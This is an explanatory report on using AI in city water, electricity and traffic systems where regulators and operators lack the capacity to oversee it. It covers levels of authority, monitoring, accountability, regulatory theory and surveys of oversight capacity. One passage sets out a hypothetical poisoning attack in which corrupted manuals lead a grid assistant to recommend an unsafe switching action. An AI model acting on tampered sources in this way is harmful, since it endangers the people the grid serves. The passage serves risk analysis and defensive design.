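# AI in water, power and transport systems where regulators and operators lack oversight capacity

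## What AI does in city infrastructure and what overseeing it requires

Water utilities, electricity distributors and traffic departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, find faults, choose equipment settings and, less often, operate the equipment directly. All three services count as critical infrastructure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage, in which the term covers the physical or virtual assets and systems essential to vital functions of society such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. A bad output from an AI system can leave a district without water or a junction without working lights, so somebody has to check the outputs.

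Overseeing AI in city infrastructure falls mainly to the operator and the regulator. The operator is the utility, agency or company that runs the service day to day. The regulator is the public body that sets and enforces the operator's duties on safety, quality or price. Oversight capacity is the staff, skills, data and money to check an AI system, and the legal authority to act on the findings. In many fast-growing cities, neither body has much of it.

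### How the three systems run today

The basic unit of control is a loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a valve, circuit breaker or motor. Cycle times for these loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's manual on computer systems that act on the physical world. A control loop does not need AI. For example, a float switch that starts a pump when a tank runs low is a complete loop.

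A city has many of these loops spread over a wide area, and a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system connects them to a central control room, such as Bengaluru's water command centre. In a water network, small computers at the pumping stations and reservoirs run the local loops and report levels, flows and pressures by radio, telephone line or cable. A server in the control room collects these reports at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), displays them to the staff on duty, raises alarms and sends back new set points.

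Electricity distribution has the same layout, but its bottom layer acts faster. Protective relays automatically open a breaker when they detect a fault, because no person could react in time. Control room staff do the slower work of moving supply from one line to another and sending out crews. A failure in one service can also spread to another. In an example from NIST, the loss of one microwave link in a transmission operator's SCADA network takes a large generator offline, the resulting imbalance blacks out a wide area, and water treatment works that draw on the grid lose power.

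The equipment at a road junction is simpler. *County and City Traffic Signal Systems*, from the US regional planning council MARC, lists a signal controller, vehicle detectors, signal heads, a conflict monitor and a link that lets a central system load new timings. Some controllers follow a fixed timetable. Others, such as those described in the Florida Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signal Control (City of Orlando Adaptive Traffic Signal System)*, adjust continuously to live traffic. The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation's *Publication 149, Chapter 11* requires extensive detection and complete, accurate flow data for adaptive control.

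The conflict monitor is an interlock, a separate device that blocks an unsafe action whatever the controller commands. The *Knowledge Base* of Jefferson County, Colorado, explains that if the monitor detects that two crossing streams of traffic might both get a green light, it forces the whole junction into flashing mode until a technician arrives. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* prescribes flashing red in every direction. So while the monitor works, a bad timing plan can cause a long queue but not conflicting green lights. The monitor does not protect against every fault, though. Jefferson County notes that strong wind or a collision sometimes twists a signal head so that the wrong drivers see its green light.

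### Where AI enters

Forecasting is the oldest use. An electricity distributor trains a neural network on past demand and weather to estimate the next day's load hour by hour. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, describes the same approach for identifying transformers likely to overload in a coming heat wave.

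Fault detection uses signs that people miss. An underground leak disturbs flow and pressure readings long before water reaches the street, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Infrastructure in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) gives leak-finding models as its main example for water. How useful such a model is depends heavily on how rare leaks are. Suppose a utility checks 10,000 pipe sections, 10 of which leak, with a model that catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of sound sections. The model raises about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. Crews would investigate about twelve places for each leak they found, and a utility with two crews might soon stop checking the alarms.

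Traffic signals are a simple example of optimisation. Google Research's *Green Light* infers a junction's current timings from Google Maps driving data, models how traffic moves through the junction, and proposes changes such as a few more seconds of green. City engineers accept or reject each proposal on a dashboard and implement the accepted ones with their own tools. Kolkata's traffic police began using the service in November 2022 and report changes at 13 junctions.

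Direct control is rarer, and the examples are less clear-cut. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana, a US electricity company whose AI system reads smart-meter data, predicts transformer failures and automatically reroutes power around problems. The system reportedly prevented 536 outages. That figure combines outages prevented by replacing weak transformers before they failed, which requires a decision and a crew, with outages prevented by automatic rerouting, which requires neither.

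### Five levels of authority

How much harm a mistake could do depends on how an AI system's output is used, as well as on its task. The same demand forecast can be displayed in a control room or used to start the pumps. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, classifies a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size or fluency. This rule also works well for city infrastructure, and at a pumping station it gives five levels.

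| Level of authority | What the AI system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Displays a forecast of the evening's demand | Works out what it means and whether to act |
| Advice | Recommends starting the second pump at 17:00 | Decides, then starts the pump |
| Action after approval | Prepares the start command and sends it once someone agrees | Approves or rejects each command |
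| Closed-loop control within limits | Starts and stops pumps inside fixed bounds on pressure and tank level | Sets the bounds beforehand, watches, and can take over |
| Closed-loop control without limits | Starts and stops pumps with nothing to block a bad command | May notice afterwards |

Green Light belongs at the level of advice because the engineers make the changes themselves. If its accept button altered the signals, it would move up to the level of action after approval. Control engineers use "closed loop" for any controller with feedback, including the float switch. For AI, the term means more narrowly that the system's output changes the equipment without a person approving each action.

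A person overseeing an AI system can approve every command or supervise a stream of them, and moving from the first to the second is the big step. Most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of the two people mean, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security. Sharma and Pursiainen make the same distinction for infrastructure. They want approval for restoring service after an outage, where an error could do major harm, and supervision for steady operation. For balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, they accept having no person in the decision, provided that engineers have built in safety limits and a fallback, meaning a simpler automatic or manual way to run the service. They base these recommendations on principle and existing standards, and did not test the scheme in a working utility.

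Short staffing in the control room can make any of these arrangements ineffective. Approval protects the public only if the person approving has the time and knowledge to refuse. Under the framework in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who cannot meet the conditions for oversight does not count as oversight. One response is to limit the AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), calls this bounded deployment.

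### Machine learning and language-model agents

Most of the AI near pumps and breakers is conventional machine learning, in which a model learns from past measurements and outputs a number or a label. Language models produce text, and the agents built on them choose and carry out a series of steps using other software. Both are used mostly in the office, on data from the plant. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, describe this division in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), written with agencies from five other countries.

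The two kinds fail differently. A conventional model typically fails through drift, a loss of accuracy as the city, the equipment or the sensors change after training. For example, a demand forecasting model trained before a large housing estate opened may keep producing normal-looking figures that fall a little further below true demand each month, until a reservoir empties on a hot evening. An ageing pressure sensor that reads low can do the same damage. Because the system keeps running, staff discover drift only by comparing the model's output with what happened. This is easy for demand forecasts, because actual demand is known the next day, but laborious for leak detection, because someone has to dig.

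A language-model agent can fail on its first day of use, in a single answer. It can describe an invented procedure as fluently as a real one. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, and one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed program. Anyone who can alter the text an agent relies on may also be able to steer it. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid company's assistant draws on manuals and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The assistant can only give advice, so limiting a system's authority does not guarantee safety when the people receiving its advice cannot check it.

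CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. More reliable models would weaken the case for that advice, but corrupted manuals would still be a problem. Agents are also subject to drift. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists drift and failed coordination together as the main way that control by agents fails. It contrasts this with manual operation, which suffers from slow human reactions, and ordinary automation, which relies on rules that miss unusual cases.

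### Assurance, monitoring and accountability

Safety assurance means showing, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe for its setting. It needs engineers who understand both the physical process and the model, records from the network in question, including days when things went wrong, and somewhere to test. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on equipment set aside for testing, then using a realistic copy with real hardware, and only then moving to the live system. Above all, assessors need the power to refuse or delay the switch-on, because without it they can only comment. They also lack a ready-made checklist, since the agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

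Monitoring means measuring how the system performs in use in order to detect faults. Someone has to keep an inventory of every AI component, a time-stamped log of inputs and outputs, and a record of what happened afterwards, including how many alarms were false. The agencies add that the log should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, so that it is possible to tell later which of them closed a valve, for example. Monitoring requires fewer specialists than assurance, but it requires them every week for years. They also need a right of access to the logs, which a vendor may hold on its own servers, and permission to switch to the fallback when performance drops below a preset threshold.

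Accountability means that an identified party has to explain a failure, repair it and bear the consequences. It requires investigators, lawyers and evidence that survives the incident, namely the logs, the contract and the version of the model in use that day. It also requires the power to demand that evidence, order repairs, and impose a penalty or compensation. Accountability is missing when an operator keeps good logs but no one is entitled to ask for them. It also fails when a law names a responsible manager but nobody recorded what the AI system did.

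### Who can compel whom

Besides the operator and the regulator, three other parties are involved. The vendor supplies the AI system. The city government often owns the utility or runs the traffic signals itself. A development lender, such as the World Bank or the IDB, may pay for the equipment.

A regulator can normally give orders to an operator under a statute or a licence. It usually has no such power over the vendor and must act through the operator, whose own power over the vendor comes from their contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask in that contract for details of the AI features in a product, notice when the vendor learns that the system can give improper advice, the ability to run without a constant internet connection, and a switch to turn the AI off. Their guidance is voluntary, however, and Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller US utilities often lack the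 bargaining power to get a product changed. A small utility may even receive AI without choosing to adopt it. Stewart and colleagues describe a meter manufacturer, Itron, that is adding AI processors to a platform supporting more than 13 million devices.

A city government that owns the utility can replace its managers and set its budget. Where one authority owns, runs and checks the service, there may be no outsider who can compel it to do anything. Traffic signals are often run this way, and in Kolkata the police operate them. A city that gets a service for free can stop using it but has no payment to withhold. Google provides Green Light free of charge, and Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that Vancouver's pilot, which runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027, is also free.

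Lenders can set binding conditions in the loan agreement with the borrower, usually a government or a public utility, and withhold money until the borrower meets them. They therefore have the most influence before they pay out the last of the loan, but drift in the AI system sets in after that.

### Why fast growth makes oversight harder

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. The report it announces, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), adds that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local institutions and data. In a fast-growing city, the data are a large part of the difficulty of adapting these tools.

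Builders and residents connect pipes and cables faster than the utility can map them, so a leak model may be unable to distinguish an unrecorded connection from a leak. Many cities supply water for only a few hours a day, so the pipes empty and refill, and a model trained on steady pressure can flag each refill as a burst. Demand also changes as new districts fill up. A forecasting model that would stay accurate for years in a stable city may need retraining within months, and the staff who could retrain it may have left for better-paid work. Turnover also leaves fewer people who can run the system manually if the AI fails, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills even among those who stay.

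The IDB lists rapid urbanisation among the pressures on Latin American infrastructure and reports that more than 40% of the region's public transport and energy agencies lack a clear digital strategy. It still maintains that any entity can carry out an AI project. Any entity may well be able to start one, but testing the system, monitoring it for years and answering for its failures take capacities that a successful pilot does not require.

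Very few researchers have studied AI oversight in such cities directly. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept for their survey, 157 cover what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and only 35 cover whether organisations can respond when something fails (a source can count under both). The survey is about security and does not focus on growing cities. The joint guidance comes from agencies in seven rich countries. IDB's *AI from the Ground Up* (2024) is closer to the setting, but it draws on 17 interviews with the bank's own technical teams, its clients and outside practitioners, and its advice is about building and adopting AI systems. Most of the evidence on checking these systems therefore comes from related work, such as accident inquiries and experiments with auditors and sensors, that was done for other purposes and often in other places.

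## Theories of whether to adopt AI before or after building oversight

Few studies directly examine oversight in fast-growing cities, so the debate about when to adopt AI rests largely on theory. Economists at the World Bank conclude from the shortage of skilled people that countries with the fewest experts have the most to gain from AI. Scholars of state reform expect that, given the same shortage, new systems will overload weak organisations. Regulatory economists ask which rules work when the regulator knows little.

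### The scarcity argument

The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Computers took over routine mental tasks, while work that needs judgement stayed with trained people because nobody could write it down as rules. AI learns such judgements from examples, so it can take on some of an expert's tasks. People may then need less expertise to enter the occupation, or workers in related jobs may take on some of its tasks. For instance, a policy analyst might use AI simulation tools to do part of a traffic planner's work. The alternative is to train more planners, but a country that expands its professional workforce today will wait a generation for the full results.

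The claim that poorer countries gain most comes from the economics of "weak links", in which the scarcest input limits a whole process. Suppose a water utility's analysts can locate 20 leaks a month and its crews can repair 50. A model that lets the analysts locate 60 would raise repairs from 20 to 50, but it would add no repairs at a utility whose analysts already locate 50.

AI can also get more out of existing equipment. Operators usually set a fixed, conservative limit on a power line's load. A model that uses the weather and the line's temperature can set that limit more accurately, which helps a city that cannot afford a second line.

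Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, uses this reasoning to argue for speed. When the bank launched the report, he said AI has "thrown developing economies a lifeline" and "they must hurry". His examples are medical care, education, judicial services and farm advice, all delivered through small, cheap tools. None of these tools operates valves or pumps. Households cannot ignore a stopped pump the way a farmer can ignore bad advice about maize.

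The World Bank acknowledges that it bases its description of these gains on economic theory and that causal evidence is still developing. It shares the cybersecurity agencies' concern about lost skills and adds that misuse does more damage where institutional checks are weak.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) uses history to argue for adoption. Germany and Japan did not lead the first wave of industrial invention but caught up by adopting proven technologies and reorganising the state to use them. Poorer countries now have fewer old digital systems to replace, so the institute thinks they can leapfrog richer ones. It tells leaders to avoid "regulating technologies not yet deployed" until the digital foundations exist, but in the same passage calls early, proportionate regulation essential. The two statements are consistent if the first warns against a comprehensive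 AI law written in advance. The institute wants sector regulators to learn from real deployments and build the capacity to decide which systems to expand, adapt or withdraw.

The German and Japanese cases support adopting technology while building the state, rather than adopting it first. Leapfrogging also works better for records and payments than for pipes. A city may have no old billing software, but a controller must work with its old water mains. The Tony Blair Institute itself describes a pneumonia-detection model that was 20% less accurate on patients from other health systems because it had learned the peculiarities of one hospital. A pump controller trained in another city could fail in the same way.

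### The institutions-first argument

Published principles for AI include audits, appeals and human oversight. In *Managing the AI Future*, a commentary for the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) accepts those principles but doubts that many public bodies can enforce them for long. Enforcement requires working connections, usable records, technically competent buyers and a channel for complaints, and a war or budget crisis can remove any of these. Her main case is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which is digitising its government. Between February and April 2026, 809 drone and missile attacks struck the region. She calls AI governance an "institutional mirage" when it exists on paper but depends on capacity that fails under stress.

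She therefore thinks the time before purchase matters most, because a buyer loses its leverage once AI is part of electricity dispatch. She does not want to slow adoption, but she would put four safeguards in the contract: a description of the data and known limitations, a log of decisions, a procedure naming who can pause or reverse the system, and a plan for running it when data, connections or staff fall short.

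Her own objection applies to some of these safeguards. An official with the right to pause a pump controller still has to notice that something is wrong, and a log helps only if somebody reads it. The plan for degraded operation depends less on staff if engineers build it into the equipment, so that the pumps revert to float-switch control when data stop arriving.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) offers an older theory of why safeguards can exist on paper for years without working. An organisation can earn legitimacy through results or by resembling admired organisations elsewhere. Where results are hard to achieve and funders reward resemblance, copying is the safer strategy. The paper calls this isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the outward form of a capable organisation without its function.

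Mozambique's system for managing public money is one of their cases. The government passed new laws and installed an advanced information system, and its system outscored those of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on donors' criteria. It averaged a B on indicators of formal change but a C on indicators of actual practice. Officials said the new systems required management skills they lacked, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. A city could likewise publish an AI policy and appoint an ethics board without employing anyone who can read a controller's log.

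A second concept, premature load bearing, means giving a young organisation tasks beyond its strength, so that it fails before it can learn. The usual remedies may not help. In parts of rural India, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in 1996. A national programme then expanded budgets, hiring and training, but a preliminary count in 2008 again found 48% absent. Donors often protect their own projects by setting up separate units with extra money and staff, which succeed but cannot be extended to the ordinary service. An AI pilot run by the vendor's engineers has the same weakness.

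Pritchett and colleagues rely on three cases they knew well and on cross-country scores, so their evidence is better for explaining how mimicry works than for estimating how common it is. They accept imported solutions where a problem has one technical answer, as with a vaccine, but doubt them for work that involves much discretion and many face-to-face dealings. Pump control is closer to the vaccine case, although the controller needs local data. Inspecting the utility that runs the pumps, like running a court, depends more on discretion and face-to-face dealings. A city may therefore be able to import a controller much faster than it can build the ability to oversee one.

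### Rules for a regulator that knows little

In *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, Wren-Lewis (2010) uses Mali to show why poorer countries need their own regulatory theory. In 2000, on international advice, Mali privatised its water and electricity company under a regulatory model that had succeeded in rich countries. Prices were to cover costs, and an independent regulator was to limit political interference. But customers could not afford the increases, the government had to pay subsidies, and constant renegotiation got politicians involved again. The foreign operator left soon after an attempted renegotiation in 2005.

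The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont objected in *Regulation and Development* (2005) that the standard theory of regulation ignored the characteristics of developing countries. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) surveyed the work that followed.

In the basic model, a company knows its costs better than the regulator does. Suppose a utility's unavoidable cost is equally likely to be 8 or 10 per cubic metre. The regulator must allow a price of 10 to keep the water running in both cases. If the true cost is 8, the utility keeps the extra 2, which economists call an information rent. A regulator that discovers the true cost can remove this rent. The expected overpayment is *v*(1 − *d*)*R*, where *v* is the chance that the utility's cost is low, *d* the chance that the regulator finds out, and *R* the rent. In this example, the average overpayment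 per cubic metre is 0.2 if the regulator finds out 80% of the time and 0.8 if it finds out 20% of the time.

In the full model, the utility can also lower its costs through effort that the regulator cannot see, so the rules must reward effort. A price cap rewards it strongly because the utility keeps whatever it saves, while reimbursing the utility's costs rewards it only weakly. Wren-Lewis describes four limits common in developing countries and how each changes the best rules.

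| Limit | What goes wrong | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator lacks the staff and audits to learn true costs | Cap prices where nobody can verify costs; keep rules simple; share experts across sectors or countries |
| Accountability of officials | An official hides a finding in return for a bribe | Weaken the profit incentive, so that hiding costs pays less; have several agencies collect the same information |
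| Commitment | The government or the company reopens the contract | Weaken the profit incentive; create an independent regulator; agree on arbitration in advance |
| Fiscal efficiency | Taxes are costly to raise, so money for subsidies and regulators is short | Rely less on subsidies from taxes; let richer districts help pay for connecting poorer ones |

These limits are large. In one survey, 44% of regulators in developing countries admitted that they lacked a good understanding of the different ways to regulate profits and prices. In Latin America, governments and companies renegotiated more than 40% of concessions outside telecoms between 1985 and 2000. In many developing countries, raising $1 of tax costs society more than $1 on top of the tax itself, compared with about $0.30 in rich countries.

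The remedies also conflict. Scarce expertise is a reason to have a single agency, but dividing regulation among several agencies is better when bribery is a risk. A strong profit incentive is useful when costs cannot be verified, but a weak one is better where bribery and broken contracts are a concern. Wren-Lewis found no theory for weighing these problems against each other and concluded that there is no universal best practice.

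Setting up a regulator also carries risks. Data on 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries suggest that well-governed independent regulators may raise companies' efficiency, while badly governed ones may lower it. One would expect this pattern if some of the agencies had copied only the form of effective regulators.

### A controller that the regulator cannot inspect

If a water utility buys an AI system to run its pumps and its regulator has nobody who can examine the model, the regulator cannot tell how well the system suits the network or how carefully the utility watches it. By the reasoning on limited capacity, the regulator could instead set rules on things it can measure, such as pressure at customers' taps and hours of supply. If the utility pays a fixed sum for each hour below minimum pressure, it has a reason to choose a good system and to switch off a bad one.

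This rule works for frequent, visible failures but not for rare disasters. A controller with a 1% chance each year of draining the main reservoir has about a 90% chance of avoiding this for ten years, so the regulator learns little from a clean record. A fine after a disaster achieves nothing if the utility cannot pay, and if the city owns the utility, residents pay. An interlock that stops the pumps at a minimum reservoir level offers better protection, because an inspector can test it without understanding the AI.

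Fines also give operators a reason to hide failures. An official who learns of a pressure failure can take a bribe to keep quiet, and a larger fine increases the bribe the official can demand. In the model, a second agency that collects the same information makes bribery less useful, as long as the two agencies do not collude. A public health laboratory with its own pressure gauges could serve as the second agency.

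The vendor creates a commitment problem because it can demand a higher fee after the staff who ran the pumps by hand have left, when the utility cannot easily refuse. This supports Aqrawi-Whitcomb's claim that buyers lose their leverage after purchase. No contract can foresee every dispute, but Wren-Lewis notes that the parties can at least agree in advance what position each will be in if talks fail. The utility could insist on keeping its data and a working fallback. Money limits all of these options. A water regulator that cannot afford an AI specialist might share one with the electricity and transport regulators, though fewer people would then be independently checking each utility.

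### Does AI save experts or require rarer ones?

The scarcity argument depends on AI reducing the total need for scarce skills, but checking an AI system also takes skill. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week scheduling pumps. An AI system cuts this to 2 hours but needs 6 hours of checks on its sensors, logs and accuracy. If an ordinary engineer can do the checks after some training, the utility saves 12 hours and the argument holds. But the checks may require someone who understands both water networks and machine learning, and if the city has no such person, no one can check the system properly.

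Sharing specialists could help utilities. One person might test a product that twenty of them use, although someone would still have to check each network's sensors. AI could also do some of the checking, which would extend the scarcity argument to oversight. AI checks would help less where they relied on the same faulty sensor as the controller.

Whether to adopt AI before building oversight also depends on the task. When a model flags a leak, the repair crew digs and finds out whether it was right, so nobody needs to understand the model. An AI controller's worst errors may appear only when high demand coincides with broken equipment, which seldom happens in ordinary operation. The scarcity argument is therefore much stronger for leak detection than for closed-loop control.

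### What delay costs

Strong institutions could take a very long time to develop. Pritchett and colleagues took countries' scores for state capability in 2008, assumed that each had risen steadily from zero since independence, and calculated how long each country would take to reach Singapore's level at the same pace. The 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and the next 15 would need 209. Nigeria would need 198 years and Pakistan 123. These numbers overstate the wait for AI oversight, because a water regulator does not need a civil service like Singapore's, and one agency can improve faster than a whole state. Even allowing for this, it is unrealistic to put off all AI until institutions are strong.

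While a city builds oversight, its residents live with the failures of the existing service. Suppose manual operation of a city's pumps fails ten times a year, and each failure leaves 1,000 households without water for a day. That is 10,000 household-days a year, and an AI controller that halves the failures would save 5,000. Suppose the controller also adds a small annual risk of cutting off 200,000 households for five days, or a million household-days. The city gains on average only if that risk is below 0.5%. A controller with a 1% risk would do more harm than good on average, but it would have a 99% chance of completing a one-year pilot without such an outage.

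If interlocks and separate local controls limit the worst failure to 10,000 households, the break-even risk rises to 10% a year, and the decision no longer requires a more precise risk estimate than a pilot can provide. Delay leaves avoidable harm in place, which makes it hard to justify where mistakes are small and visible, but it is much easier to justify where one fault could cut off the whole city.

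### The facts in dispute

Nobody in this debate recommends adoption with no oversight, and Aqrawi-Whitcomb explicitly rejects keeping AI away from weak institutions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The Tony Blair Institute expects governments to withdraw systems that perform badly, while Aqrawi-Whitcomb expects them to be unable to. Evidence from utilities that tried to switch off an AI system after several years would help settle this, especially if it showed whether anyone could still run the pumps without it.

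The theories also differ on whether organisations learn oversight by practising it. The Tony Blair Institute thinks regulators will learn from real deployments, but under Pritchett and colleagues' theory, an overloaded regulator may learn only to look competent. Wren-Lewis suggests that a new agency should begin with a few basic tasks and take on more as it succeeds. Whether overseeing a pump controller is a basic task depends on how many hours it takes and who can do it.

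Whether to adopt AI before building oversight also depends on how many of today's failures it would prevent and how often it would cause new ones. The choice depends heavily on whether dangerous faults show up early in measurements that a poor regulator can afford. If water pressure falls for weeks before a failure, the regulator can hold the utility to its results without understanding the software. If the first sign is an empty reservoir, the city needs inspectors who understand the controller, or physical limits that the controller cannot override.

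## Surveys of oversight capacity in governments and utilities

Whether a city should wait before adopting AI depends partly on how much oversight its government and utilities can already provide. To try to measure this, the World Bank sent its AI and Data for Better Governance Survey to governments in 129 economies for the 2026 World Development Report. Sixty answered at least one part, and 57 answered the core part.

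The World Bank reports that 80% of the low- and lower-middle-income countries surveyed had at most a basic mechanism for evaluating the performance of their governments' AI investments, and more than half had none.

### What counts as a basic check

"Basic" here means tracking whether the project is being carried out and how much people use the AI. For a leak-detection model, for example, these checks cover little.

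| Answer | Methods included | What a water utility could learn about its leak model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing |
| Basic | Monitoring of implementation, usage statistics | Whether the model is installed and how many alarms staff open |
| Advanced | Assessments of service quality, cost-benefit analyses, independent audits, other methods | Whether crews find leaks where the model flags them, and whether the water saved is worth the cost |

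Usage statistics can mislead. If a pressure sensor starts to fail, the model may flag more leaks and staff will open more alarms, which will make the tool look more popular.

The World Bank recommends setting a standard, based on how well people do the task without AI, before the system goes into use. The buyer should then test the model on local data. Once it is running, people should re-check a random sample of its decisions, and an alert should go off if the share of cases the model flags changes sharply. That alert would probably catch the failing sensor. The bank acknowledges that re-checking by hand takes a lot of time and expertise.

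The "advanced" category is also broad, since it includes "other methods" and a single cost-benefit study would seem to qualify. Some of the governments in the remaining 20% may therefore be no better than the others at noticing when a model's performance declines.

### How much 24 countries can show

The 80% figure is based on only 24 countries, 12 low-income and 12 lower-middle-income, so it represents about 19 governments. A different answer from one country would change it by about four percentage points.

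The countries that did not answer are a bigger problem. Across all income groups, 44% of the governments contacted completed the core part. If the same share held for poorer countries, the 24 replies came from about 55 requests. The true share with weak or no evaluation would then be 35% if all 31 governments that did not reply had advanced methods, and 91% if none did. The higher end seems more likely, since a government with nobody in charge of AI may have had nobody to fill in the form, but the survey data cannot confirm this.

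The answer "none" is also ambiguous. A government with no AI projects has nothing to evaluate, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it bought some. The survey is good evidence that weak evaluation is common among the poorer governments that replied, but it does not reliably measure the exact share.

A government's report that it has a national oversight mechanism is even weaker evidence about a particular city. A government can truthfully report an advanced mechanism because its digital ministry audits the model that screens tax returns, while the water utility in the country's second city may be running a pump controller that the ministry doesn't know about. A large electricity company may also have excellent engineers in a country with no national mechanism.

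Knowing that an oversight mechanism exists is not enough to judge how much work it can handle. If a national unit can evaluate four systems a year and 40 utilities each run one, each system will be evaluated once a decade. A demand forecast in a fast-growing city could go wrong many times between evaluations.

### Indian power utilities

Subramaniam (2026), in *From Meters to Machine Learning*, surveyed power distribution utilities in two Indian states, Tamil Nadu and Odisha, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. He concludes that strong digital infrastructure, interoperable data (data that one computer system records and another can use) and in-house capacity will determine whether AI can deliver results at scale.

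His conclusion is about getting benefits from AI, but the same three things matter for checking AI. For example, if a model predicts which transformers will overload, an analyst can check a forecast by adding up the smart-meter readings of every customer on the transformer and comparing the total with the forecast. This requires working meters and a person who can do the analysis. It also requires a reliable link between two sets of records, because the billing system may list customers by account number while the network map lists them by pole. Without that link, the utility may never learn how accurate the forecasts are.

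Even the better utilities appear to be short of analysts. Down To Earth's *Smart meters promise power sector turnaround* reports that senior officials admit advanced Indian utilities use less than a quarter of their smart-meter data, mainly because they lack dedicated analytics teams. Shalu Agarwal of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, told the magazine that turning the readings into something a field engineer can use takes IT, finance and operations skills.

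The figure of a quarter is an estimate by officials. Unused data does not always indicate failure, since a monthly bill needs only one reading a month, however many the meter takes. The reason officials gave matters more, because a utility with no analysts to study its meter data has no obvious candidates to check a model trained on that data.

According to Power Line's *Discom Digitalisation* (2026), India's main distribution reform scheme ties central funding to outcomes that include smart metering and digital integration, and in late 2025 the power ministry issued advisories encouraging AI in distribution. The government is also trying to address the shortages. It plans to pilot a shared system for exchanging energy data in 2026–27, which could help with interoperability, and Down To Earth mentions ministry training programmes meant to bring data skills to local offices. It is unclear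 whether utilities will have enough analysts before they deploy the models, but a survey repeated every year or two could show this.

### Africa's electricity regulators

The African Development Bank has scored electricity regulation across Africa since 2018 in its Electricity Regulatory Index. According to the Africa Energy Portal (2025), the index has three parts: governance, which covers the legal and institutional setup; substance, which covers whether regulators put policies and rules into practice; and outcomes, which cover the effects on utilities and consumers. The portal describes outcomes as the most important.

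Because the index scores governance, substance and outcomes separately, it is unusually useful for testing the theory of isomorphic mimicry. A regulator that has copied only the form of a capable one should score well on governance and badly on outcomes. The same division would suit AI oversight. Governance would cover whether a regulator has the legal right to demand a utility's AI logs, substance whether it has ever asked for them, and outcomes whether doing so has prevented any outages. A country with an AI law but no body to enforce it would score only on governance.

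The average score on the index was low in 2022, at 0.495 out of 1, up from 0.456 in 2021. The World Bank (2022) reported these figures when it and the African Development Bank announced African and global versions of the index. Vivien Foster, then the World Bank's chief economist for infrastructure, said the global version showed systematic gaps in regulators' independence and in how they set tariffs in practice.

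The 2024 edition, which covers 43 countries, is more encouraging. According to the African Development Bank (2025), Kenya and Senegal came first, and outcomes improved the most of the three parts. Mshana (2025) sees this as a sign that reform is beginning to deliver. If regulators were only copying institutional forms, governance scores would probably rise without outcomes improving.

Nigeria ranked 15th with a score of 0.747, up 27% on 2022, according to Radio Nigeria. But a researcher on the country's power reforms writes in allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores Well On Electricity Reform Rankings* that the reforms look solid on paper while Nigerians still lack consistent, affordable and reliable power. This is compatible with Mshana, since outcomes can improve from a very low level and remain poor. Still, the overall score alone gives a misleading picture of the electricity supply to Nigerian households.

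Outcomes are an imperfect test of a regulator because a new power station can reduce blackouts and a drought can cause them, however good the regulator is. The bank also collects its answers by surveying the regulators and utilities themselves, which have an interest in the results. The index involves nearly 270 questions, and according to the Africa Energy Portal, its method is under review to make it more rigorous by combining data science with expert consultation.

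The index measures electricity regulation in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI oversight. A low score suggests that a regulator would struggle to oversee AI, since one that cannot get reliable outage figures from a utility is very unlikely to get the logs of an AI controller. A high score is much weaker evidence of the ability to oversee AI, since a regulator can be excellent at setting tariffs without employing anyone who has tested a machine-learning model.

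### Readiness for the most advanced AI

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the agents built on them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, using 22 indicators and information that was public by the end of August 2026.

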